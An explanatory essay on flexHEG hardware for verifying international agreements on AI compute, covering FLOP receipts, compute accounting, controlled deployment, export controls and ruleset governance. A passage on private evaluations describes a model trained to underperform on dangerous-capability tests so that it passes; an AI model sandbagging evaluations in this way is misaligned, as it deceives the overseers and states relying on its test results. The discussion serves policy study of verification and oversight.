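# FlexHEG and the verification of international agreements on AI compute

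## The verification problem and the device proposed to solve it

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed security system for AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic behind AI models. In a flexHEG, a small second chip called the guarantee processor monitors the AI chip, and a tamper-proof casing called the secure enclosure surrounds both. The guarantee processor can sign statements about how the owner has used the AI chip, and in some versions it can also block uses that break a rule. Its designers hope this would let rivals such as the United States and China make agreements about AI and check each other's compliance without handing over models or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through its chips, rates flexHEG-based claims as still requiring research and development.

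### Why states cannot simply look

A government that worries about advanced AI may still decline to restrain its own developers, because it could fall behind if a rival carries on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that major states will not accept significant limits without credible assurance that their competitors accept them too. This requires one party to show compliance and another to check it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls these parties the prover and the verifier, and in a mutual agreement each state is both.

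In a simple agreement, each side might promise not to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is measured by its total FLOP count, and hardware by its speed in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement could set its threshold in either unit. Verifying a limit on the total, however, requires knowing what the chips actually ran.

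Satellite images and intelligence work can give a rough idea of a rival's data centres and power supply, but not of the computations inside, and Harack and colleagues judge such one-sided methods to be of limited use here. The good evidence is inside the data centre, in logs, code and snapshots of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Giving inspectors access to it is risky because anyone who copies the weights has the model, the training methods would help a rival that is behind catch up, and the same machines may be running military work.

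### The transparency-security tradeoff

Arms control ran into this difficulty long before AI did. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call it the transparency-security tradeoff: inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state. They work it out in a model with two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A could monitor it. In each period an attempt to arm costs B an amount $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and monitoring detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. If B remains closed to inspectors, so that A relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold only when

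$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda\,[W-V].$$

The right-hand side is what B could gain by cheating, where $W$ is what B can expect once newly armed, $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what B risks. $S$ is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and B loses its share if the cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because monitoring detects the attempt first. Better monitoring raises $\tau$, and cheating stops being worthwhile when $\tau$ reaches a minimum level, $\underline{\tau}$.

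Inspections can raise openness, $\tau$, to any level. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But they also learn other things, and the more A learns, the better A would do in a conflict. Above some level $\bar{\tau}$, A prefers exploiting the information to keeping the deal. A deal with inspections therefore requires $\underline{\tau}\le\bar{\tau}$. When the tradeoff is severe, no level of openness satisfies both sides.

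Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The contested sites included palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the office that ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, agreed on verification in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Early talks stalled over a proposal for "anytime anywhere" inspections, which American officials eventually decided they could not accept themselves. Negotiators later settled on narrower access, with a sensor at a production site that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A flexHEG would do roughly the same for computation. The tradeoff does not fully determine whether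 states accept verification. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead wary rivals to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

AI looks like a hard case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. The tradeoff gets worse when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place where other secrets are kept. The same chips can run a commercial chatbot or train a military model, and the model's weights are stored in the memory that a verifier would most want to examine.

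A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would in principle solve the problem. But states doubt that such an inspector would stay neutral or report any cheating it found. They also fear that the other side would infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM, the United Nations body that inspected Iraq. A regulator within one country might rely on cloud companies as go-betweens, but Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find or create a body that every side would trust with such access in an agreement between great powers, so they propose using a machine instead.

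### Inside the device

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version called an interlock, which occupies the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. The interlock can record or stop whatever passes, and it can probably read the chip's memory too. Large training runs are spread over many chips, and each chip in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication, but the traffic between chips, which the interlock can record, reveals the larger job. The interlock's position also reduces the verifier's need to trust the AI chip's internals.

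Each device holds a private key, which is a secret number for signing statements, and a matching public key that anyone may have. A verifier with the public key can confirm that a particular device produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange signed records of their work and combine them (the next section covers these receipts). The verifier may then receive only a claim that training a model took less than some number of FLOP, while the exact figure, the data and the weights stay private.

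The guarantee processor would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure so that only a chosen recipient could read it. Petrie and Aarne give order-of-magnitude estimates for Nvidia's H100 chip: encrypting all traffic on the fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11 per cent. Designers could avoid the need for memory encryption by enclosing the chip and memory together.

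The scheme depends on keeping the private key secret, since anyone who extracted it could sign false statements. The secure enclosure protects the key. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the enclosure's walls and monitors its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage manipulation and sudden temperature changes, and a battery powers them when the main power is off. An alarm erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. An optional feature also destroys the AI chip, for instance by discharging capacitors through its circuits or, more experimentally, by igniting a reactive material on its surface. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

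The enclosure is awkward to engineer because it must let heat out while keeping everything else in, and Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Its strength is a more serious problem, because the device is meant to reassure states about each other, and Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can likely defeat the best enclosures available today. They find the cost per device of such an attack difficult to estimate.

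The design is meant to be open source because no government would want a closed foreign device on the main data path of its AI chips. Such a device might hide a channel for spying, a remote off-switch, or a deliberate flaw that lets insiders cheat. With a public design, each side's experts can study the plans and compare them with scans of randomly selected chips. One reason to use a separate guarantee processor is that it can be small and simple, and its makers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Publication may not be enough for a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a designer could hide a subtle weakness in a published design, especially in the physical defences, where the science is less settled than in cryptography.

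"Flexible" refers to the firmware, the low-level software on the guarantee processor. Because the processor is general-purpose, a new kind of claim or limit needs new firmware but no new hardware. The device would accept only updates with the right signatures. It could also require a fresh update every three months, say, and block the AI chip if none arrived. In the conference talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, suggests much more frequent updates, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could use them in an AI emergency.

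### Proving a claim and enforcing a rule

FlexHEGs can be used for verification or enforcement, and much of the argument about them depends on which use people have in mind. Verification lets owners prove something about what their chips have done or are doing, while enforcement means that the guarantee processor blocks a computation that would break a rule. If the rule is a cap on training FLOP, verification lets only a state that stayed below the cap produce a signed statement saying so, and the other states must decide how to respond to one that went over. Under enforcement, the guarantee processor stops the run before it crosses the cap.

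Verifying claims about the past and enforcing rules about the future require different enclosures. For claims about the past, tampering only needs to leave traces, since this deters anyone who hopes to cheat unnoticed. For rules about the future, the enclosure must also disable the AI chip before an owner who no longer minds getting caught can remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

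Enforcement is attractive where punishment fails, as it may with terrorists who are indifferent to it or states strong enough to resist it. But enforcement is technically harder than verification, and it gives whoever writes the rules an easy way to control everyone's chips. Verification alone gives states no new coercive power. Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle course, the binding commitment, in which owners choose to put their own chips under a rule they cannot lift for a fixed period.

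Neither job includes determining the chip owner's intent. A chip performs the same computations whether its owner is looking for security holes in a computer system to repair them or to break in.

### How the aims changed

The concept came from David Dalrymple ("davidad") of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. In the original vision, the chip would independently apply a ruleset agreed among many states. It would report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict its own updates, so that none could add a duty to report. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, presented this as an alternative to chip registries, geolocation and human inspections.

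Later in August 2024, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues published an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They proposed the device as a substitute for the missing trusted third party and ruled out any "phoning home" without the owner's permission. ARIA then commissioned a fuller study, which came out in three parts in April 2025. Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the first part, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the other two.

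By then the four had concluded that key parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, at least for early devices. They reasoned that a chip cannot detect malicious intent, and that nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them when its owner is trying to fool it. Some information therefore has to go to an authority. The original scheme also needed the rule-checking, updates and physical defences to be essentially flawless, and Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it has been widely used. Occasional physical inspections are therefore likely to be necessary, and inspectors need a registry of who has which chips and where.

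Restricting future rules would be just as hard. Engineers would have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" in a formal language, then enforce the definition in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Even if they succeeded, the governments in charge of the rules might not agree to accept such limits. States might also regard a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty, and such a ruleset could be less stable than an arrangement based on verification.

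The 2025 study therefore treats enforcement as one of several possible configurations. A major alternative is verification, in which users choose to send out at least minimal information. A government could compel its companies to send it, but the chip itself would not force them to. For early devices, the four researchers now think that verification without forced updates, perhaps with binding commitments, comes closest to the privacy promised in the original vision.

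The shift was still incomplete in the February 2025 talk, where Dalrymple defined a flexHEG partly by the power of governments to stop computations whatever the owner did, and by updates that could permanently rule out certain future policies. Two months later he co-wrote a report that called such updates most likely infeasible on early devices. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts verification first and treats enforcement as a secondary option. It proposes spending about $30 million over three years to develop the technology until industry could take over.

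Time may be the tighter constraint. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, because the data centres that companies are building this decade may still be in use when far more powerful AI arrives. Yet they estimate that chips with flexHEG built in would displace other chips at the frontier only 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work had started in April 2025, that would have happened at the end of 2028 at the earliest. They are therefore interested in retrofits, such as replacing the network card that links a server to the rest of the data centre. Retrofits would be quicker to install but may be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

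## What states could prove about training, deployment and exports

### Adding up a training run

A cap on training computation is the simplest commitment for a flexHEG to verify, because it only requires counting. The counting is still awkward, because a large run passes partial results among thousands of chips, and the total has to count all the work behind the final weights exactly once.

Each guarantee processor would attach a receipt, a signed record of what its chip computed, to the data the chip sends out. In the scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, if devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, a guarantee processor can merge their receipts into one for X + Y + Z FLOP. It can then issue another receipt that gives only an upper limit on the total, and the verifier receives only that one. The devices can trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training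 started from, and so produce a claim such as "this model used less than $10^{25}$ FLOP".

Petrie and Aarne have every device keep a list with a separate FLOP count for each chip that could have influenced its data. The device sends the whole list along with any data, and the recipient changes an entry only if the incoming figure is higher than its own. A single running total would count some work twice when data travelled in a circle. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its own result back. B's total is 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. A list of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

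Data from outside the system leaves a bigger gap. A developer could finish one run, disguise the results as ordinary training data and feed them into a second run whose compute count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could inspect samples of outside data and sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data, which the devices' records would have to match. Or the devices could accept outside data only after a long delay. They calculate that with a cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a delay of three months, a developer who chained runs together would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$.

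Some computation could still go uncounted. If a developer uses a model to generate reasoning examples for training its successor and discards the failed attempts, the successor's receipts may omit the computation used for those attempts. A developer could also train several networks, each below the cap, and route every question to whichever one handles it best. The networks barely communicate, so a device running one of them cannot easily detect that the network is part of a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than one large model, so a lower cap could compensate. Regulators could also watch for many similar runs at the same time.

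### Accounting for the rest of the capacity

A receipt for one model is not evidence about any other, so to show that it trained nothing larger, a state has to account for everything its chips did. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. The owner supplies receipts for all its workloads and shows that none of them contributed to a forbidden run and that together they add up to the site's capacity. Guarantee processors can certify that a chip was idle or switched off, so unused capacity need not look suspicious.

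Take an invented site with 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Thirty days is about 2.59 million seconds, so in that time the site can do

$$10^{4}\times10^{15}\times2.59\times10^{6}\approx2.59\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The agreement caps each model at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The site's receipts cover $2.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP, with $9\times10^{24}$ for one training run, $8\times10^{24}$ for another, and $8\times10^{24}$ for answering users' queries and for idle time. The two training runs would exceed the cap if they trained a single model, so the receipts must also show that neither run used the other's results.

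That leaves about $9.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP unexplained, or 3.5 per cent of capacity. This is harmless in a single month because it is less than a tenth of the cap. But a developer could save the half-trained weights and continue each month, and a hidden run would then pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in the eleventh month. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders across months. It also has to add them up across sites, because eleven sites like this one could together reach the cap in a single month if they could exchange the data unnoticed. The accounting covers only chips that the verifier knows about.

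### When the same computation buys more

A FLOP cap limits what models can do only indirectly, and it becomes less effective as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year. After two years, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would produce a model that would have taken $3.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP at the start. To hold capabilities steady, states would have to cut the cap to about $2.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, but more than three times that much compute goes unexplained every month at the site in the example. Faster algorithmic progress therefore requires more precise accounting as well as lower caps.

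Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances usually improve large training runs too, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use the strongest models to defend against weaker ones in other hands. On this view, states have to keep renegotiating an agreement's thresholds as the frontier moves, but the agreement need not hold every actor below a fixed level of capability forever. This reply is reasonable if the worry is a terrorist group with a small cluster. It is much less convincing if the agreement is meant to stop the frontier from moving, because the states that respect the cap would give up the lead that is supposed to protect them.

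### Deploying and testing models

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on suitable chips without its safeguards. Controlled deployment would prevent this. Before the weights leave a flexHEG, the device encrypts them so that only another approved device can decrypt them. The receiving device runs the model only with the required safeguards, such as a second AI system that monitors its behaviour. Each device can also log where it has sent the weights, so a developer could prove that they have never left a particular group of devices.

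A company could then offer its model from a data centre in a country it does not trust, while customers there keep their queries private. A state could show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rivals could agree to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each deployed model, since each might otherwise cut back on supervision to get ahead. The model's owner could still choose the method of supervision.

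Controlled deployment depends more on physical defences than a training cap does. A cheater would have to compromise a great many chips to hide a large training run, but compromising one device may be enough to steal a model.

Safeguards on the chip also cannot detect malicious intent, because they have access only to the computation. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a chip steering a drone would have trouble determining that it was steering a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A trusted outsider could supply the missing context, but would then have considerable power over who could use the chips and for what purposes. It may be more feasible to block narrow categories of work, such as processing certain kinds of dangerous biological data, or to require authorisation for large training runs.

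States may also want evidence of what a model can do, which receipts for its training do not provide. A flexHEG could run a private evaluation, in which the developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and the device releases only the result. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the tester keeps the questions secret so that nobody can train the model on them. Engineers have already built a prototype using the confidential-computing features of existing hardware, which protect data during processing. Private evaluations would also need few devices, so if flexHEGs were scarce, states could use them only to test finished models and leave the training unverified.

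A secret test fails, however, if the model performs worse than it can. A developer could train a model to give poor answers to anything that looks like a test of weapons knowledge, and the device would correctly certify the low score. An agreement to stay below a capability limit depends on low scores, but a test can only show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Receipts could in principle show that the developer never trained the model to underperform. But checking this means examining the training in detail, which Petrie and colleagues think would be very difficult while preserving privacy. They regard robust evaluation as an open problem.

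### Following exported chips

Exporting states want to know that a chip sold to an approved buyer has not been passed on to a forbidden one. To check the chip's location, a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends it a message and times the signed reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must travel there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It is probably closer, because cables and electronics slow the signal. The owner can add delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip reply sooner.

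Petrie and colleagues expect such location checks to identify the country and usually little more. For extra privacy, the device can itself time its exchange with the landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. Any chip that can prove its identity could take part, but FlexHEG's secure enclosure would make it harder to extract the chip's key and put it in a decoy near the landmark.

Location checks can expose smuggling, and an operating licence can also make a smuggled chip useless. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and the chip stops working unless it is renewed. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner could block a message ordering the chip to stop but cannot forge a renewal. Whoever issues the licences could also shut down a law-abiding owner's chips. To reduce this risk, the device could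 always allow chips to run in small clusters or on approved workloads, such as running a model that authorities have judged safe.

Licences would also help with chips that are reported missing. A government could report some chips as lost and send them to a secret data centre, and its story would be plausible as long as chips do sometimes get lost. If the missing chips need licences, they will stop working when their current licences expire. The other states still need assurance that the government has not secretly renewed those licences. A government can prove that it issued a licence by showing it, but to prove that no licence exists, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its signing key.

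A forbidden customer can also use a chip without moving it. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. A location check would not reveal this, and a full flexHEG might not either, since Petrie and colleagues list the real beneficiary of a workload among the things it cannot verify.

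### The US rules that were meant to create demand

The flexHEG researchers hoped that export controls would help bring the technology into use. In January 2025 the United States issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. From 2026, approved operators in a middle tier of countries would have had to protect controlled models even from employees with physical access to the machines. Petrie and colleagues imagined that operators would want hardware that could prove their compliance, that governments would later require it, and that rival powers could eventually build an agreement on a system they had seen working.

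According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, including the export category for model weights. This removed the government requirement to protect weights, but developers still have commercial reasons to do so, which was the other source of demand that Petrie and colleagues counted on.

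The same November rule addresses the remote access that a location check misses. BIS (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity, and linked data centres count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. A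 flexHEG could help show how much computing a customer account had used, but the exporter would still need company records to find out who owned the account.

Congress is considering a location requirement in the Chip Security Act. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Either location signals or periodic audits would qualify, so the law might not lead to any new hardware. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

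The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, may disagree in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the mandates, said Nvidia staff had told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

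In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a slate of chip-export measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes this as the last approval that three such bills needed to join the package. Congress had not yet published the text, and the act was not yet law.

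### Covering some chips or all of them

The value of all these proofs depends on which chips have flexHEGs. In a targeted deployment, states would fit them to only some chips, such as those exported to risky destinations or those in data centres that train the most powerful models. If those data centres verified nearly all their work, outsiders could check whether every publicly available model matched a verified training run. A company that released a model it had trained elsewhere would then reveal the unverified training run.

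A government might be content to keep such a model to itself, though, and targeted deployment leaves all the other data centres unchecked. Enforcement adds little, because an owner willing to break the rules openly can move the work to ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in devices that block the transfer of a powerful model's weights to ordinary chips.

Comprehensive deployment would put flexHEGs on all new AI chips for data centres. Users who weren't working on AI would also take part, for example by proving that their chips had run only physics simulations. Older chips, consumer graphics cards and any chips a state made in secret would remain outside the system. Aarne and Petrie think states could probably exempt consumer cards, since large stockpiles would be easy to notice, but small groups could still use them to run or adapt a model.

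With verification alone, comprehensive deployment still depends on owners fearing the consequences of refusing to report, and a smuggler can just stop reporting. Enforcement would cover this case because a smuggled chip would still block forbidden work wherever it ended up.

### Balance of power or sovereignty

States could combine these tools into larger agreements. Aarne and Petrie worry that AI may speed up AI research so much that a small lead becomes impossible to close. A state that expected this might attack while it still could, even if everyone's AI was safe. They distinguish guarantees that preserve the balance of power from those that only protect other states' sovereignty.

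To preserve the balance of power, states would have to stop anyone from getting too far ahead in AI. They could cap the computation behind each model, but a state with more chips could still run more AI systems as researchers, find better algorithms and extend its lead under the cap. A limit on total data-centre capacity would reduce this advantage and would require only good chip tracking. Caps on capabilities would target the lead more directly, but models could underperform on purpose when tested.

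States could also share models through controlled deployment, in which a leading state puts its best model on a rival's flexHEGs. The rival could use the model in private and the leader could not take it back, but the rival could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The leader might charge a market price. Making the devices enforce the sharing is harder, because something like an escrow agent would have to confirm that the rival had received the model before the leader could use it.

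States could also give each other a veto. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding operating licences. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto regularly, but it would give a lagging state a way to press the leader to slow down or share. A veto over frontier training runs alone would be less drastic but harder to implement. More ambitiously, states could move all frontier development into a joint project and use flexHEGs to check that nobody was doing it elsewhere.

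A sovereignty guarantee would restrict the leader much less, since it could keep advancing as long as it did not threaten others. It might promise not to develop anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. Limits on known technologies such as missile defence are familiar arms control, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once imposed them without special chips. To cover technologies that nobody has thought of yet, verifiers would have to monitor the leader's whole research effort. Aarne and Petrie think this might be more feasible than it sounds if AI systems on flexHEGs eventually do most of the research, but it would be very intrusive.

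Alternatively, the leader could promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. A flexHEG might verify that a drone's AI had learned to refuse offensive missions, but some strikes on enemy territory arguably count as defence, and the owner might replace the chip when war broke out. Aarne and Petrie rank this proposal among their most speculative ideas.

A leading state would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty rather than a balance of power, because it could keep its lead and most of the benefits. A lagging state has good reason to insist on a balance of power. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it could be too far behind in technology and wealth to have much leverage, so it should bargain while its existing strength still counts. A balance of power is also easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and FLOP but cannot list every future technology that might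 defeat a deterrent. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect leading states to be strongly motivated to find ways to make a guarantee of sovereignty credible.

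## Who would set the rules, and whether states would keep to them

### Two kinds of agreement

In a verification-based agreement, states use chips to prove compliance, but the chips do not block violations. Ideally, every state that can make AI chips would join, fit flexHEGs to a large share of its data-centre chips and use them to show that it is keeping to agreed limits. If a state breaks the limits or stops supplying proof, the others have to retaliate by means other than the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that the other states would probably stop complying too. That would leave everyone in a more dangerous world, and fear of this outcome keeps states in compliance.

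In a ruleset-based agreement, chips refuse computations that break jointly approved rules. No state can change the rules alone, so none can leave the agreement immediately. A state with its own chip industry could still leave by making chips without flexHEG, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react. This guarantee matters most to a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, because it gives that state lasting influence over the technology.

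Chips cannot detect every danger from the computation alone, so Aarne and Petrie suggest using them to block a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright. For other powerful models, states would share verified test results.

### Changing the rules

A fixed ruleset would soon be out of date, so the chips have to accept new rulesets. Whoever controls these updates has great power over the chips. In Aarne and Petrie's basic procedure, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, controls them. The manufacturer builds the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, which accepts a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. Any approver can therefore veto a change that would harm it.

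Under a unanimity rule, the approver least worried about a risk can block tighter limits. If two of three blocs want to lower a training cap after an alarming test result and the third thinks they are exaggerating, the cap stays where it is. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also makes such a block more likely and slows decisions about a technology that changes quickly. Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

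A new ruleset has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it. Each update therefore expires, for example after three months by the chip's internal clock, and the chip locks unless the owner has installed a newer one. Early versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. Another option is to require owners to prove which version they are running and retaliate against those who fall behind. But if chips can return to an old version, an owner could prove that it had updated and then switch back. If chips cannot go back, a state could delay updating until everyone else had updated, and it would be the only one free to break the new rules for a while.

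Because each ruleset expires, every chip stops if the approvers cannot agree on the next one in time, so any approver can demand concessions by refusing to sign. More seriously, an approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by withholding its signature. The procedure therefore lets some smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current ruleset.

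An approver could use extensions to cheat. Suppose that all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. If one signature is enough, the chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but in a group of three it also lets any two members block an extension and make demands of the third. If the only approvers are the United States and China, the only choices are to require both signatures, which lets either side block an extension and make demands of the other, or to require one, which lets either side cheat.

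Chips could report which ruleset they are running, but a government could falsely claim that chips still running the old ruleset had been lost in transit. A more ambitious solution would put each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

### Alternatives to unanimity

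States could vote instead. In a k-of-n system, an update needs k out of n votes, and some states may have more votes than others. If n is ten and k is seven, a state needs four votes to block an update alone. The others could outvote a state with fewer and pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore bargain for enough votes to block updates, which would bring back the veto. They might still accept a supermajority rule that gives no state a veto if they wanted a way to restrain any state that became too powerful and didn't know which state that would be.

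A chip with an expired ruleset could fall back on a restrictive baseline ruleset that always permits small computations, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development, expiry would do much less damage and states might not need extensions at all. An outvoted state could also reject a new ruleset and run its chips on the baseline. Keeping the veto might even become acceptable, with frontier development continuing only while every major power consented. But major states would probably not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research, and a baseline would be very hard to build into early devices.

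Under a ratchet, rules can only become looser. This is easy to arrange, because if updates never expire, owners will install only those that give them more freedom. They need not fear that a later update will make their chips report on them. But nobody can force owners to install a security patch or accept tighter rules when a new risk appears, so a ratchet has to start out strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments choosing one after a major incident that proved the danger was real but left its size uncertain. The chips might at first block all large computations and later allow particular kinds of work. As algorithms improved, states would need to lower the original size threshold, which the ratchet would prevent.

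### Abuse of power

Governments could also use a system that can restrict most of the world's AI chips to weaken a rival or silence critics. Aarne and Petrie reply that if the system only verifies compliance, chip owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. Changing a ruleset requires the consent of several states. If chips need operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of those states would have to refuse one before an owner lost the use of a chip. States could also limit the system's purpose in national law, and should put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not personal devices.

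Most of these safeguards do more to protect states from each other than to protect people from governments. Governments that agree on little else might all want to restrict a model that helps their critics, and the right to refuse gives little protection under a government that punishes refusal. A baseline ruleset would protect individuals better, because no government could use the chips to ban small models everywhere.

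Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments are unlikely to build anything like this unless they come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology in power and danger. In that case they would impose some oversight anyway, and flexHEGs could make it more private and more multilateral. This is a fair objection to comparing flexHEG with a world that has no controls, but it gives no reason to expect that governments would use flexHEGs only against the dangers that justified them.

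### When cheating pays

Some critics expect any agreement on AI to collapse because the temptation to cheat would be too great. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival states or blocs. If both keep the agreement, they preserve the balance of power and avoid catastrophe, and each receives a payoff of 1. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race. With probability $P(\text{doom})$ the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI systems, and both receive 0. Otherwise one side wins and receives $U(W)$, while the loser receives 0. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability $P(W\mid D)$. Multiplying these together gives the cheater's expected payoff, so cheating does not pay if

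$$U(W)\,(1-P(\text{doom}))\,P(W\mid D)<1.$$

In their main example $U(W)$ is 1.5, so winning is worth 50 per cent more than the status quo. This is a compromise, since a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put $U(W)$ between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. They set $P(\text{doom})$ at 0.1, partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the risk should be higher in an uncontrolled race.

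With these values, $1.5\times0.9=1.35$, so the cheater's chance of winning must stay below $1/1.35$, or about 0.74. In an even race it would be 0.5. A cheater would therefore need a considerable head start, and Aarne and Petrie think flexHEGs could plausibly expose the cheating before the cheater gained one. But the result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If $U(W)$ is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, barely above even odds, and $P(\text{doom})$ would have to rise to about a third to raise the threshold to 0.75.

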